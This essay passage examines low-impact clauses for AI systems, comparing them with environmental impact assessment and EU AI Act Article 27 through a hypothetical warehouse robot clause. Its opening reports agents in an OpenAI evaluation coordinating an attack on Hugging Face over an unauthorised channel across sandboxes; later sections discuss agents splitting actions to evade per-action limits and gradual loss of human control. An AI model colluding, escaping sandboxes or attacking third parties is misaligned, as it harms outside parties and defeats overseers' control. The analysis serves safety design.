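The other incident happened at OpenAI, where agents in an evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the channel, all in separate sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to keep programs apart.

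Some proposals for low-impact AI depend on keeping AIs separate from each other. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a laser that has to deflect an asteroid, a task that no low-impact AI could do alone. One AI calculates the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one. Each assumes that the other is switched off and that the laser will therefore miss, so each can count its own answer as low impact. They note that the scheme fails if the two AIs can observe each other.

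They also list the opposite danger, that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. If a clause allowed each of 1,200 agents an impact of ε, the total could reach 1,200ε even if the agents never communicated. If they did communicate, each agent's effect could depend on what the others were doing, and a verifier that checked the agents one at a time would not account for this.

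## Which lessons carry over to AI safety specifications

Since at least 2018, lawyers and social scientists have borrowed from environmental law for AI, mostly its reports rather than its hard limits. The result is the algorithmic impact assessment, a study of how an automated system may harm people, ideally written before anyone uses the system. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) gave public agencies an early framework, similar to environmental assessment, to help the people affected judge where, if anywhere, a system was acceptable.

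Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, argues that such assessments are most useful when a project's effects are hard to measure and the builders, who know most about them, have too little reason to investigate. In his view, the assessments aim to make builders think about harm while they can still change the design, and to leave a record for later policy. He expects the first aim to be difficult in the short term, because firms would be assessing themselves while worrying about profits and lawsuits. The record could be useful even if compliance is patchy. Canada already requires an assessment for automated decisions in government, but Selbst cites a newspaper report that raises doubts about how often officials complete it.

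In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) compared impact assessments across several fields and concluded that a measured "impact" is only a proxy for harm. An environmental assessor compares pollutant levels in a river with what they would otherwise be, but doesn't measure illness among the people who drink the water. They fear that companies will choose measures that suit themselves and capture little of what people suffer. They also want a separate body with the power to order changes, and treat environmental law as a fairly good model for this, which is only partly right. They write that NEPA lets agencies demand changes from private developers, but the US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act itself doesn't require anyone to mitigate harm.

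### Article 27 before anyone has to follow it

The nearest equivalent of NEPA for AI is Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, which requires some organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk AI system. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer group CECU, lists the organisations covered as public bodies, providers of public services, and financial firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price certain kinds of insurance risk. It calls this scope limited. A private warehouse company, for example, would normally not be covered. The article also excludes AI systems used in critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*). Like NEPA, it requires a report but sets no limit on harm.

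The duty was to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, postponed it to 2 December 2027. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, calls the law a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, from a legal centre for non-profit groups, predicts that companies will rush non-compliant systems to market before that date. If they do, releases will bunch before the deadline much as mines and factories bunch below a size threshold.

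According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, a draft form appeared on 16 November 2026. The Commission will take comments until 15 January 2027 and wants organisations to try the form on their own systems. Nobody has yet had to file an Article 27 assessment, so there is no evidence on how many harms these assessments miss.

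The start may be slow. The EU's rights agency, FRA (2025), found that many people who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas don't know how to assess risks to rights systematically. This finding comes from interviews in several countries, so it isn't a measured rate. Help is becoming available. Mantelero's *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) set out the main elements of a model form two years before the Commission's draft. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes public authorities through five phases. Rijo's *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (2026) describes a free desktop program from Catalonia's data protection authority.

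The legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* lets an organisation build on a data protection assessment that already covers some of the same issues. This avoids duplicate work but calls for some caution, because the American offshore regulator also relied on earlier documents and overlooked the risk of a blowout in doing so.

### A clause for a warehouse

The comparisons below between environmental findings and low-impact clauses are inferences, except where a named source makes them.

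Suppose a supplier sells an AI system that directs 40 robots in a warehouse and calls lorries to the loading docks. Its world model covers the robots, the stock, the staff and the building, and ends at the gate. A task list names the changes that are part of the job, such as where each box is. The supplier proposes this low-impact clause:

> No action may have a significant effect on anything outside the task list, compared with the moment before the action.

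### Who sets the limit

The word "significant" lets the supplier decide which impacts count. In the ten assessments from British Columbia, consultants working for developers explained away every impact predicted to exceed a threshold. A supplier could similarly dismiss impacts by defining "significant" too narrowly before the verifier starts work.

The comparison holds well and also applies to the AI system, which measures its own impact in Armstrong and Levinstein's design. The verifier should therefore use a predictor that the system cannot alter, and an outside inspector should choose the measures, the limits and the baseline.

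> No action may change anything outside the task list by more than the inspector's limit for that thing, compared with its state just before the action.

Suppose the inspector allows a robot to block a fire exit for at most 30 seconds. This limit is a proxy, of the kind Metcalf and colleagues describe, for whether people get out of a burning building, but it is a fairly close one.

An outside inspector still depends on the supplier for information, as regulators depend on developers. Selbst warns that professional assessors may also come to depend on the industry for their income, which is a reason to pay the inspector from a levy on all suppliers. In Yukon, a public board found significant harm in nearly every project that overlapped with caribou habitat, yet still recommended approval for almost all the projects it assessed. The clause prevents approval despite excessive impact because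 the verifier can't certify a plan that breaks the limit, though the inspector could still raise the limit.

### One total for every copy

All 40 robots could stop at the same fire exit for 20 seconds each, one after another. Every action would meet the 30-second limit, but the exit would be blocked for more than 13 minutes. The baseline makes this worse, because if each robot arrives just as the previous one leaves, the exit was already blocked "the moment before" and the new robot appears to change nothing. The plants on the polluted river raised the same problem.

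The total may also build up across sites. Suppose the supplier has 300 customers, and each customer's warehouse draws 200 kilowatts to charge its robots at two in the morning. The grid then has to supply 60 megawatts, but the verifier at each warehouse checks only 200 kilowatts.

> In any one day, all copies of the system together must not change anything outside the task list by more than the inspector's limit for it, compared with what would have happened that day if every copy had been switched off.

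The inspector now allows each exit to be blocked for five minutes a day. A daily limit works for exits because a blocked exit does no lasting harm once it is cleared. Permanent changes, such as damage to the building's foundations, need a limit that never resets.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or output materially influences a decision about a person. The same principle covers agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The Commission wants to assess split designs as a whole to prevent circumvention. The guidelines concern which systems count as high-risk, so they don't limit total effects, but they address the same tactic as the rules against splitting a quarry.

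Adding up impacts is easier for the supplier than it was for the authorities in north-eastern British Columbia, because software can log every action of every copy. But a clause in one supplier's specification can't bind a competitor's robots, which may be charging at the same hour. Only a public authority or the grid operator could set a limit for all the robots.

### Exemptions

Suppose each proof delays the robots by a second, so the supplier asks to exempt moves shorter than two metres. Most such moves are harmless. But the exemption would give the planner an incentive to avoid the delay by dividing a 20-metre trip into eleven exempt moves, much as owners of Indian mines seem to have divided their leases.

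Exemptions also go out of date, as those covering the Macondo well did. An exemption written for light robots could still apply after the warehouse buys heavy ones.

> An action needs no proof if the inspector has exempted its class. It still counts towards the day's total, at the highest value found in a random sample of that class. The exemption ends when the software, the robots or the building changes.

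The sample has to be large. If one exempt move in 1,000 blocks an exit, an inspector who samples 100 moves has about a 90 percent chance of missing the problem, and one who samples 3,000 has about a 5 percent chance. Robots make thousands of moves a day and cameras can record them, so this check is much cheaper than revisiting excluded oil wells. Even a large sample can miss a very rare disaster.

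The AI Act also has an exemption, which lawyers call the filter. According to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* (2026), a system in a high-risk area may escape the stricter rules if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines* (2026) reports that exempt systems still have registration and monitoring duties. This improves on the American exclusions in one respect, because registration creates a list of exempt systems that somebody can sample. But providers make the initial assessment themselves, so the party being checked again applies the test.

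### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

A formal world model avoids much of the vagueness that Culhane found in American forecasts, because verification requires numbers or ranges. The supplier could still use a range so wide that no measurement would contradict it, but the proof would be harder because the top of the range has to stay under the limit. The supplier is instead tempted to make the range narrower than the evidence supports.

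Measurements can reveal this if the supplier doesn't control the sensors and some of the sensors are in places where the model predicts no change, unlike the monitoring wells at the invented quarry.

> Each morning the system publishes a predicted range for every quantity that has a limit. If a reading from the inspector's sensors is outside that range, the robots return to their bays until the inspector has found the cause.

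The robots return to their bays because a robot that halted in place might block an exit. Krakovna and colleagues made a similar point with their driving agent, which would crash if it did nothing.

The literature on algorithms also supports checking again after launch. Watkins, Moss and colleagues observe in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that assessors who work before launch rely on existing information, such as earlier uses and laboratory tests, and that different impacts become apparent at different times. Article 27 only partly addresses this. An organisation must update its assessment if it considers that something has changed, but an organisation that never measures anything may never see a reason to update.

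### Minimum values and offsets

Every robot warms the air a little and makes some noise, so a limit of exactly zero would keep all of them in their bays. Dutch officials came close to such a limit by counting nitrogen deposits too small for their model to predict reliably. The inspector should therefore set a minimum size for the effects she counts, no lower than the smallest effect that her sensors and the model can reliably distinguish from zero.

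It matters whether the minimum below which an impact is ignored applies to each action or to the total. Suppose the minimum for blocking an exit is ten seconds and the limit is five minutes a day. If the minimum applied to each action, 40 robots could block the exit for nine seconds each, six minutes in total, and none of it would count. If it applies to the day's total, all six minutes count and the limit is exceeded.

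The clause also needs a rule on offsets. The system might block the north exit for nine minutes and clear away pallets that usually block the south exit for the same length of time. The average time an exit is blocked stays the same, but someone at the north end would be worse off if a fire started during those nine minutes.

> A daily total below the inspector's minimum value counts as zero. A reduction in one place or kind of harm does not make up for an increase in another.

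A method for researchers with EU funding has a similar rule. It rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right and doesn't average across rights, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). This appears to be the method in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an advice note that isn't official EU guidance. A low-impact clause can include the same ban on averaging. Leaving out numerical scores, as the method does, would be harder because a verifier needs something to compare with a limit.

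A ban on offsets also prevents some good trades, as in the recommender example, where the system could reach the best total only by giving up some well-being. In a warehouse, losing such trades is probably acceptable. The designers of a system that manages a region's power supply would face the same pressure to allow trades that the Dutch provinces faced. They would at least need to credit only reductions that have already happened and would not have happened anyway.

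### A proof has no objectors

The revised clause is stricter than most environmental law. If the predicted total exceeds the limit, the verifier issues no certificate. Nobody can then rescue the plan, as the consultants in British Columbia did, by arguing that the breach is temporary or that the warehouse was already noisy. People will still argue about the limit itself, as they have in the Netherlands, and will probably direct those arguments at whoever writes the specification.

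But the certificate covers only the variables in the model. The warehouse model ends at the gate, so it leaves out lorries waiting in the street. A planner that scores schedules by how full the docks are will call lorries early, and they will queue outside an ambulance station, but the predicted impact will be zero. The inspector may also miss the queue if all her sensors are in the building.

A human manager could make the same mistake, but an optimizer can compare far more schedules. Suppose one schedule in a million satisfies the clause, saves money and does serious harm outside the model. A manager who compares 20 schedules has a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding one. A planner that compares ten million will find about ten, and will choose one of them if it is the cheapest. A dishonest developer is worse in one way, because he can hide a plan on purpose, whereas the planner can't deliberately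 shift harm to a street that its model doesn't contain. But the search still shifts waiting time to that street, because the model doesn't count waiting there.

The ambulance crews would notice the lorries on the first morning, and environmental law gives people like them a way to object. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) notes that NEPA made agencies respond formally to every comment on a statement, including comments on matters outside the agency's own goals. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds that people harmed by an agency's decision can sue, and argues that who has to answer to whom matters more than what the report contains. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up* says the law gave affected communities and scientists a say, so lawmakers didn't have to become experts on every hazard. All three draw these lessons for algorithms in general,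 so applying them to formal proofs is an inference.

At Muskrat Falls, Inuit communities raised the danger to the estuary, and the developer's monitoring eventually covered it. A mathematical proof has no such channel unless somebody builds one. Article 27 doesn't guarantee one either. CECU objects that it has no binding requirement for public participation, and *Proposing PaFRIA* notes that the Act only suggests involving stakeholders, in one of the recitals that explain its purpose. The warehouse clause could go further:

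> Anyone may report harm, including harm the model leaves out. The inspector must answer every report within a week and may stop the system in the meantime. If the report is right, the supplier must extend the model before the system restarts.

People can use this channel only if they know that an AI system is calling the lorries, so the supplier would have to publish the clause and the boundary of the model. Some reports would be mistaken or malicious, and each could stop a harmless system for a few days. The channel also works poorly for slow or distant harm. The botanist at the fen would have as little reason to complain about the software that runs the pumps as about the quarry.

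### If the world drifts

The clause treats harm as a departure from what people asked for. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned this idea in a forum debate about impact measures. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout and has developed such measures, quotes Christiano's objection in a list of possible reasons for pessimism about them.

Christiano thinks people would want advanced AI to change the world a great deal, for example by enforcing agreements on dangerous technology or improving institutions. In the bad outcome he considers most likely, AI makes the world change faster and grow more complicated until people lose control of it. They don't stop to think for long, because they doubt that everyone else would wait. Such a catastrophe would not happen because somebody wanted a small impact and got a large one, so he asks in what sense the terrible outcome involves more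 impact than the intended one. He accepts that low impact would be useful if people could transform the world, had decided not to, and feared doing it by accident, but he thinks that situation quite unlikely.

The same thing could happen on a small scale in the warehouse. Each year the owner adds another job to the system's task list, perhaps ordering stock, then setting prices, then hiring. After ten years nobody on the staff can run the warehouse without the system, yet it has never broken the clause, because every change was on the list.

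Christiano thinks that people who expect society to stop a gradual drift are making the same mistake as people who expect slow environmental disasters never to happen. The long series of approvals in the Blueberry River case supports this view.

A defender of impact measures could fairly reply that limiting every system also slows changes nobody requested, which gives people more time. To slow requested changes, the inspector would have to limit the growth of the task list itself, for instance by requiring the staff to run the warehouse by hand one day every three months.

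TurnTrout also lists competition as a problem. Safety measures take money and time, and if people know how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, the first developer to set the limit too loosely or drop it could cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint. A clause that one supplier adopts voluntarily can't prevent this. Christiano's objection is weak against a clause for pumps or a warehouse, where the owner wants a narrow job done and nothing else disturbed, but much stronger against relying on such clauses to keep a whole society on course.
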